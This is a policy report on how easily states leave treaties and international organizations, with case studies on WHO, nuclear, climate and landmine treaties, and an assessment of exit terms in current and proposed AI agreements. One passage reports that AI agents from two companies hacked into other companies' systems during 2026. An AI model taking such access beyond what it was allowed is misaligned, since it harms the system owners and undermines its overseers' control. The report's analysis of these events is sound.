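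Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that a good compliance record may only mean that a treaty's duties were easy, because states choose which treaties to make and avoid those they expect to break. They imagine a school board member who has backed cuts to music funding. She counts few mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and few at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

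To compare treaties, Downs and colleagues measure their depth, meaning how far states have to depart from what they would have done without the treaty. They then ask how much punishment is needed to sustain treaties of different depths. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A 5% cut holds if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. But even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts get deeper.

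Real treaties give them some support. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, let both sides keep their existing land-based launchers and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. In the 1990s, states agreed to deeper trade commitments and at the same time made retaliation much easier.

Some evidence counts against the view that deep treaties need enforcement. Its proponents admit that the treaties eliminating intermediate-range missiles and cutting strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War look deep and had no provisions for enforcement. They discount these cases because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons no longer exists. That reply is weaker for the intermediate-range treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Critics can usually dispute how deep a treaty is, because judging depth always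 requires guessing what states would have done without it.

Withdrawal records are hard to interpret because states may agree only to duties they would have met anyway. If no party leaves the Pandemic Agreement in its first twenty years, the treaty may be durable, or its duties may be too light to be worth escaping. To tell the difference, researchers would have to know what governments would have spent on laboratories or shared in an emergency without the treaty.

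### What the example leaves out

Ruritania has so far been a single decision-maker with a fixed d, but real governments can lose elections. A leader who expects to leave office in two years may care little about benefits that arrive later, which lowers d, but may also want to bind a successor.

Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, build a model of environmental treaties around this wish. In the standard version, without political turnover, a treaty that makes members take full account of the harm they do each other can hold at most three countries. With turnover, the largest stable number of members, m, is given by:

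m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/r²)

β is the extra discount factor a government applies to the future because it may lose power. It equals 1 when there is no extra discount and falls as power changes hands more often or the political parties disagree more. The ratio r is the harm a unit of pollution does in another country divided by the harm it does at home. If β is 0.8 and r is 0.1, a treaty can hold eight members. If the harm is the same everywhere (r = 1), the limit is still three.

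Pandemic preparedness may be closer to the first case, since a disease laboratory protects its own country first. But in this version of the model, later governments can't leave the treaty. An exit clause makes a treaty safer for a government unsure about the future, but less useful to one that wants to bind the next government.

The example also leaves out reputation. Helfer expects a government that leaves lawfully and explains its reasons to lose less trust than one that cheats, though leaving a major organization may do more lasting damage than breaking a single rule. The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that the damage depends on who was affected. Using data on all treaties registered with the UN, he shows that a withdrawing state's former treaty partners later ratify fewer agreements with it. Losing those agreements would lower Ruritania's payoff after leaving and give it another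 reason to stay.

Finally, some leaders want to leave for its own sake, because their supporters see the organization as a threat to sovereignty. American dues to WHO, for instance, were too small to explain the US withdrawal alone. Suppose Ruritania's leader gains an extra 2 in political support for every year outside the treaty. Leaving then yields 7 in the first year and 3 in each later year, compared with 3 a year for staying, so even a perfectly patient government would leave. An exit fee of 2 would still leave a first-year payoff of 5, and the leader might win more support by refusing to pay it.

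## What does the record of other treaties show about exit and binding form?

States rarely leave treaties, and an international organization usually survives when a member leaves. It is less certain that making a commitment binding gets states to do much. Outside trade and finance, researchers have found little evidence that treaties achieve their aims. Enforcement is the only design choice that seems to help, and the Pandemic Agreement lacks it.

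### How often states leave

Helfer, who compared exit clauses to insurance, found that governments left multilateral treaties 1,547 times between 1945 and 2004 and ratified them 32,021 times, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. The number of exits grew over the decades, but so did the number of treaties and states. Exits as a share of all ratifications up to that point held steady or fell slightly. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a party.

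Many of these exits were routine, such as leaving an outdated labour convention. But Helfer excluded notices that governments cancelled before they took effect, and exits from treaties with no exit clause, so neither the American notice to WHO in 2020 nor Argentina's departure would count.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counts only cases in which one state left and the others remained bound. He finds 572 such cases from 1945 to 2010, less than 1% of the number of ratifications (74,255).

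*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organizations. It reports no recent increase, but its data end before Trump's second term.

Governments are more likely to leave when their policies have diverged from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to have less influence later. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no consistent link with nationalism, though other researchers dispute this. By some calculations, about 90% of threats to leave produce no result, but a few succeed. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, won lower costs and then dropped the threat during the waiting period.

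A government can also stop supporting an organization without leaving it. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew its support from an agreement or organization. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) counts only 12 organizations that the United States formally left between 1919 and 2011. The first count is higher partly because it includes treaties.

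### Do states come back, and do they win reforms?

About 40% of states that left an organization later rejoined it, according to the 2024 study. The figure is about half in the same researchers' 2026 paper, perhaps because that paper covers more recent years.

The United States rejoined six of the 12 organizations it had left. The median time from announcing an exit to rejoining was 14 years. It took five years to return to the International Labour Organization and 52 to return to a marine research council. A return on that timescale would come much too late to prevent cuts like WHO's.

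A state that returns may leave again. The United States left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring before the United States rejoined in 2003. But the US government also wanted international support for the Iraq war, so it is hard to know how much the reforms mattered. South Africa rejoined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1993 without any reform there, because apartheid was ending.

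The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the mid-1990s, and it responded by cutting staff and restructuring. These reforms did not bring the United States back, but they persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Denmark and Switzerland also pledged extra money. Britain eventually left in 2012, and Denmark followed in 2016.

Using the UN's treaty records, Schmidt's *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (2024) finds that the remaining members reform a treaty more often after a state leaves it. But they reform similar treaties with comparable memberships less often, and this loss outweighs the gain. Schmidt attributes the loss to damaged relations with the state that left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American exit may have helped WHO's other members finish the Pandemic Agreement. If Schmidt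 is right, the harm would appear in other negotiations that include the United States, where few people would connect it with WHO.

Leaving seems to do a state only modest harm. Schmidt found a 7.9% fall in later agreements over seven years, and only among the state's former treaty partners. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) find worse political risk ratings and a lower chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, but limited material losses. The Security Council effect doesn't apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat.

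### Organizations that die or stop achieving much

Of 561 international organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23 years. In the 2024 study, 136 of 532 organizations ceased to exist, but in only 7% of those cases had any member withdrawn before that happened.

The study also tested whether an exit raises the risk that an organization ceases to exist the following year, controlling for its size, field and region. An exit by an average member had no clear effect. Losing a founding member raised the risk about fivefold. Surprisingly, the risk appeared to fall after an economically powerful member left.

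Both striking results rest on very few deaths. An organization in the sample had about a 0.7% chance of dying in a given year, so fewer than one death would normally follow 100 exits by powerful members, even if those exits had no protective effect. The model's estimate is so extreme that probably no deaths followed such exits, but that is almost no evidence that the exits were protective. By the same arithmetic, the result for founders probably depends on two or three deaths. Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge.

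The United States was both a founder of WHO and its largest funder, so these findings point in opposite directions for WHO. WHO's size and technical role are better grounds for expecting it to survive, because large organizations and technical ones survive more often. *Between Crisis and Revival* finds that regional organizations often become stronger through the changes that follow exits and threats to leave.

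Survival is a low standard, though, since an organization can count as alive in the 2024 study if it keeps a headquarters and meets once a decade. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classes about 52% of international economic organizations since 1950 as functioning, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which continue without achieving much. She finds that active organizations tend to have secretariats that can attract talented staff and make policy independently. This comparison is more worrying for WHO, which has cut staff.

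### Nuclear weapons, climate and landmines

Averages hide how differently exits can go. The table compares the notice that three treaties require with what the departing states did.

| Exit | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months, with reasons | Announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the next day |
| United States, Paris Agreement (first exit) | One year, after a three-year bar | Notice on 4 November 2019; out on 4 November 2020 |
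| United States, Paris Agreement (second exit) | One year | Notice on 27 January 2025; out on 27 January 2026 |
| Five European states, Mine Ban Treaty | Six months, with reasons | Notices in mid-2025; out between December 2025 and February 2026 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids all but five of its parties to have nuclear weapons. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, but suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 North Korea argued that it had only one day of the notice period left to serve. Many governments rejected that argument, but the parties have never agreed on whether North Korea left.

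North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. No other party left in the two decades after the announcement, and most continued to accept inspections. Most of the treaty's practical work therefore continued, but it failed to stop the one state that left. Full notice of withdrawal might have given other governments time to bargain, but it probably wouldn't have changed much else, because North Korea had been hiding nuclear work while it was still a party.

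Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country has to submit plans for limiting its emissions but chooses its own targets. Countries can't give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for them, and they then have to wait another year to leave. Trump announced the first American exit in June 2017, but because of these rules it took effect only on the day after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined on taking office, and the United States was out for only 107 days. When Trump withdrew again in his second term, the three-year bar had expired, so the exit took only a year and he had almost three years of his term left. The Pandemic Agreement's two-year bar would likewise delay only withdrawals made soon after a country joins.

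No other country followed the first American exit from the Paris Agreement. Schmidt describes other parties publicly reaffirming their commitment, while the chair of the group of least developed countries called the exit a "betrayal". Funding was less durable, since the first Trump administration refused to pay $2 billion that the United States had pledged to a climate fund for poorer countries. Compliance was patchy even among countries that stayed, and most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for new plans.

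Rejoining the Paris Agreement may be harder for the United States next time, because Trump's January 2026 order withdrawing from international bodies also covers the 1992 UN climate convention. Only parties to that convention can join the Paris Agreement.

The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, forbids the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, with Poland the last to leave, on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving together, so the withdrawals were more a coordinated response to a shared threat than a case of countries copying one another. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay.

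Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a party at war remains bound until the fighting ends. Instead, it declared the treaty "suspended" for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow suspension. The wartime rule has kept Ukraine legally bound, but its government no longer accepts the ban.

It is too early to judge how the five exits have affected the treaty's practical work. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new use, production and acquisition of mines among the causes. But the five states were bound by the treaty until the last days of that year, so their exits can't explain the rise, which ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes mainly to Myanmar's civil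 war and to Syria. At least 58 states and territories are still contaminated, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), and the remaining parties can continue clearing mines without the five.

### Do binding treaties achieve their aims?

The largest review of this question appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. Steven Hoffman, who led it, writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team spent ten years on it and searched 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 of higher quality.

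In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. In those five fields, the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

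These results are discouraging for the Pandemic Agreement, which relies on the kind of reporting and oversight that didn't help elsewhere. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies also had no measurable effect, and treaties seemed to achieve less when more countries took part in the talks. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large groups weaken a text until everybody can accept it.

The studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. If so, the Pandemic Agreement may already have produced some of its benefit during the negotiations.

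Still, a treaty may have had an effect that nobody managed to measure. The studies cover only 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Governments publish trade figures every year, but wars or outbreaks that a treaty prevented are much harder to count. A pandemic treaty might need decades of data before anyone could evaluate it this way.

Some individual findings also look more like correlation than causation. The review associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with a decrease. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. In that case, the convention is associated with more child labour because it attracted some governments that were unlikely to protect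 children, not because it caused the increase.

The finding on enforcement has a similar problem, because states may accept sanctions mostly in treaties they already intend to keep. The threat of expulsion is also weak against a government that wants to leave, so it may improve compliance without preventing exits.

### Why comparing binding and non-binding agreements is hard

States choose whether to make a commitment binding, and their reasons for choosing also affect how they behave afterwards. Comparing what they do under treaties with what they do under non-binding declarations therefore doesn't isolate the effect of binding form.

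Suppose ten governments already plan to spend 20% more on disease laboratories, and ten others plan no change. The first ten sign a binding treaty because it requires nothing beyond what they already plan to do. The others prefer a declaration. Five years later, spending is up 20% among the treaty's parties and flat among the rest. Every government did what it would have done anyway, but comparing the two groups makes the treaty look effective.

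The error can also run in the opposite direction, because governments may promise less when the promise binds them. A treaty might require a 5% increase in spending and achieve full compliance, while a declaration might call for 30% and achieve 10%. The declaration would then have produced twice as much new spending, despite its lower compliance.

Assigning the legal form at random would solve this, but no government would agree to it. Researchers can instead compare behaviour before and after an agreement, which at least accounts for differences that existed from the start. They have done so for both a binding and a non-binding WHO instrument.

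Global cigarette consumption was already falling when the WHO tobacco treaty was adopted in 2003, and *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* finds no significant change in the rate of decline afterward. Consumption fell faster than expected in high-income countries but was higher than expected in low- and middle-income ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses interviews in four high-income countries to study WHO's non-binding code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Most interviewees reported no significant policy change as a direct result of the code, either eleven months or four years after its adoption.

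Neither instrument looks powerful, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of legal form, because smoking and hospital recruitment are very different problems, and an interview about policy is a different kind of evidence from cigarette sales. Smoking might also have declined more slowly after 2003 without the treaty.

### Did exits spread in 2025 and 2026?

Several exits close together can look like a chain reaction even when the governments are responding to a common cause, such as a budget crisis or a hostile neighbour. Each government might then have left alone, whereas one that imitates another would otherwise have stayed.

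The longest list of exits came from the United States, which announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a few of these are formal intergovernmental organizations, out of about 90 to which the United States belongs. Some, such as the UN University, don't have member states. The order reflects one administration's foreign policy and is not evidence that exits spread from country to country. Canada similarly left three organizations in the early 2010s after an austerity budget.

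Most past exits were isolated, but exits by powerful states are an exception. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in 2019 that contagion from other states' exits was one of the main factors behind withdrawals, and they still think that a powerful member's exit makes others more likely. After Britain left UNIDO in 2012, eight more states had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. Even these exits aren't clear evidence of imitation, because many European governments were cutting their budgets in those years.

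Argentina is the strongest recent candidate for a state imitating another's exit, because it announced its departure from WHO soon after the United States did. But its president had his own long-standing objections to pandemic lockdowns, so it is also plausible that the two withdrawals had a common cause.

Iran's notice that it would leave the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which is part of WHO, is a less clear case of imitating the United States. The agency has its own membership and dues, so a state can leave it and remain in WHO. Iran would also have had little reason to pay to keep its WHO vote if it were preparing to follow the United States out of WHO.

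Calls in Israel to leave WHO are harder to classify. The American exit may have encouraged them, but Israel's disputes with UN bodies long predate it. Israel's government was still taking part in WHO's Executive Board in February 2026.

One state's exit can also discourage others from leaving. Support for European integration rose in other member states after Britain voted to leave the European Union, and the difficulty of Britain's exit seems to have deterred imitators. Leaving WHO has had fewer visible consequences for the departing government, since nobody has collected the money the United States owes the organization.

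Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, say that a sharp rise in exits would break with the usual pattern, although exits peaked around the Second World War and early in the Cold War. So far only Argentina has followed the United States out of WHO. The departures from UNIDO took five years, so it is too early to rule out more withdrawals from WHO.

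## How easily could states leave the AI agreements that exist today?

States could leave today's AI agreements very easily, because most international commitments on AI have no legal force. The only treaty on AI in general, a Council of Europe convention, is not yet in force, and once it is, parties will be able to leave with little more than three months' notice. Otherwise, governments have relied on summit declarations, voluntary cooperation between officials and, in the United States, promises from companies. In November 2026 states also agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not agree on whether those rules will be binding.

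### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires parties to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to make someone accountable for harm, and to consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses (Council of Europe, 2024). Many duties are qualified, as in the Pandemic Agreement. For example, parties must require testing before a system's first use only "where appropriate".

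Suppose a welfare office in Ruritania uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit. The convention applies in full, even if a company runs the system for the office. If a private bank uses similar software to decide on loans, Ruritania has to "address" the risks but can choose how. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

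Norway chose to apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Union will rely on its own AI Act. A party may change its declaration at any time, so a new government could weaken the rules for companies without leaving the convention.

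The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The convention therefore leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI, including military systems and powerful models that a company is still developing.

The convention's research exemption does not extend to testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This limit may matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The convention would arguably cover a test in which an agent broke into a hospital's patient records.

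### One ratification out of five

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later Albania became the 21st signatory, joining others including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. In late October the Dutch database still listed only the EU's ratification.

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the other four ratifications had arrived at the end of October 2026, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

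The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three the convention needs from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three have to come from the 15 non-EU Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The threshold is still low, since Andorra, Iceland, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the convention into force with the EU. Its entry into force would therefore be weak evidence that it could influence the leading AI companies.

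The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it, so its only obligation is a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. China cannot sign because it took no part in the negotiations. States in that position can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party must consent. It will therefore be much harder for some states to join than for any party to leave.

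### An exit in under four months

Under Article 35, a party may denounce (formally leave) the convention "at any time" and without giving reasons. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the Council of Europe received the notice. If it received Ruritania's notice on 10 March 2030, Ruritania's obligations would end on 1 July. The convention has no equivalent of the Pandemic Agreement's two-year bar, so a government could give notice as soon as its country became a party.

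The AI convention's short notice period leaves little time to reverse a decision to withdraw. Under its rule, the notice of withdrawal that the United States gave WHO in July 2020 would have taken effect on 1 November, two days before the presidential election that led to the notice's cancellation.

Parties that stay in the AI convention face little pressure to comply. They have to report on their work within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention does not provide for fines or a court. The parties may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for seriously violating the organization's principles, but they have no such penalty for breaking the convention.

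The domestic law that parties adopt may outlast their membership. Each party must set up or designate independent bodies with enough power and resources to oversee compliance. If a party left, its regulator would keep working until the government abolished it or cut its budget. The EU adopted its AI Act before it ratified the convention, and the act would remain in force if the EU left. Joining and leaving therefore probably change very little within the EU.

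The convention may become outdated, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. One government could therefore block any change to the 2024 text, although willing states could still make additional agreements.

### Leaving a summit declaration

The best-known non-binding agreements on AI come from a series of summits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration created no membership, dues or notice period, so a government can leave the process by skipping the next summit or by attending without signing.

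The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but declined to sign its declaration, which about 60 countries supported. Britain had hosted the first summit, which produced the Bletchley declaration, 15 months earlier. Its government complained that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Neither country had to notify anyone, and neither renounced the Bletchley declaration, so it is unclear whether either had withdrawn from an agreement.

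Attending a summit isn't much evidence of commitment either. A year later, the United States sent a delegation to the next summit, in India. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, promoted "the rejection of global governance" there, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

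The UN General Assembly created two more permanent bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for governments and others. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so the panel could keep working if a major government lost interest, but that government could ignore its reports. The dialogue is more vulnerable because its value depends on who attends.

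Government institutes that test AI models also have an international network, which ten members founded in November 2024 with the United States as its first chair. Their technical staff compare methods and run joint tests through the network. A government could leave by no longer sending its staff, much as the United States has restricted its health scientists' contact with WHO. It could also stay but change what its own institute does. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

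In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A week later, President Trump explained why he had not wanted to cooperate further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The channel is useful only while officials on both sides are willing to answer.

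### Six companies and the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, is an agreement between companies and the US government. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) says that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and cites reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text. No other government is a party, although people around the world use these companies' products.

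The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. They also said they would work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House published some. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

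- **31 December 2026.** Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **31 January 2027.** Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These deadlines mostly cover starting work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years and still have met all of them, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

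Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Good compliance would then be weak evidence that the Accord had changed anything, as with treaties that are easy to comply with.

### What if a company stopped complying?

The Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The text doesn't rule out making the promises law later, but for now a company can drop them without notice.

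The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to act. Seven companies made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and the legal analysis *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce them because it can pursue companies that break public promises to consumers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in August that the FTC was still pursuing false statements about what AI products can do. A promise to hire an auditor is a different kind of statement, so it's uncertain whether a case over one would succeed.

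The threat of FTC action would probably deter quiet neglect more than open exit. If a company advertised its compliance with the Accord but had never hired an auditor, the FTC could argue that it had misled its customers. The FTC would have much less to object to if the company announced that it was leaving and stopped claiming to comply.

Informal pressure may be stronger. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says a separate "voluntary framework" for releasing new models is effectively licensing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That happened before the Accord existed, but a company considering defying the White House would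 surely take it into account.

This kind of pressure lasts only as long as the administration wants to use it. Trump could lose interest in the Accord, or a successor could drop it. Only concern for their reputations and whatever law applied anyway would then constrain the companies. Foreign governments that had come to rely on the audits would have no right to demand that they continue.

### Autonomous weapons: talks that may not produce law

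States decided in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus. After an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, the conference agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to the Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to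 more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to American opposition. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the instrument.

Calling this a collapse seems slightly too strong, since states had discussed the subject for 13 years without agreeing to draft anything. Still, the decision restricts no weapon, and a government that dislikes the direction of the talks has more influence if it stays than if it leaves, because it can block any text it opposes.

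If the talks produce a binding protocol to the convention, each state can decide whether to accept it. Under Article 9, a party can leave the convention or any protocol it has joined with one year's notice. But, as under the Mine Ban Treaty, a party at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the fighting is over.

Supporters of a ban could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s when it produced only weak restrictions on landmines. They would get a stronger text sooner, but probably without Russia or the United States.

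### Exit terms in December 2026

| Commitment | Form | Parties | Notice period | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Three to four months | None |
| Summit declarations | Non-binding statements | Vary by summit | None | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Open to all UN members; panel experts serve personally | None | None |
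| Network of AI institutes | Voluntary cooperation | Ten founding members | None | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promises | Six companies and the US president | None | None stated; FTC action or informal pressure possible |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Decision to draft rules, binding force undecided | 128 parties to the 1980 convention | None for the talks; one year for the convention | None for blocking or leaving the talks |

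## What would an AI agreement need to survive the exit of a major power?

Under the terms researchers have proposed so far, an agreement to limit AI development could probably survive the exit of a small country, but not the exit of the United States or China. To sustain the agreement after a major power left, the remaining members would have to keep that state from gaining much by leaving, and they would need money, chips and expertise that did not depend on it. Less ambitious agreements, such as those on reporting incidents or testing models, would need much less.

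### Exit terms in the draft treaties

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would cap the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what models near the state of the art used in August 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

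Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a member could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, the same test as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face "Protective Actions" if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first, but could then sabotage or bomb a data centre.

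MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as a process for orderly withdrawal. It would probably deter Ruritania, the fictional state from earlier examples, from leaving. A Ruritania with 10,000 AI chips would lose them all if it withdrew and would struggle to buy more.

The same terms look unenforceable against a major power. The treaty's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had broken the rules. If the United States gave notice, it would be expected to send its chips wherever a council that included China approved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea is far weaker than the United States or China.

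The legal basis for the strikes is also doubtful. The draft relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many governments dispute, and a treaty can't normally remove the rights of a state that has left it. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, says that its drafters are not well versed in international law and expect that several treaties will be needed.

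In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich proposes a five-year limit on computing power, with withdrawal allowed in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He imagines that a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would have just enough time to respond.

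Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and allowed no exit for about 14 years. The precedent is mixed, because when Japan gave notice in 1934, the treaty ended for every party two years later. Omitting the clause also may not stop a determined government from leaving, as when Argentina declared its withdrawal from WHO without a recognized right to do so.

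The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and explain what events have endangered it. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it.

### Can one state defeat the others' restraint?

Cooperation against disease is useful even when it is incomplete. If 190 countries report outbreaks promptly and five don't, everybody still gets most of the warnings. A limit on AI may not work that way. If the danger is a system that could harm people everywhere, one state could expose everyone to it by building it, even if all the others refrained.

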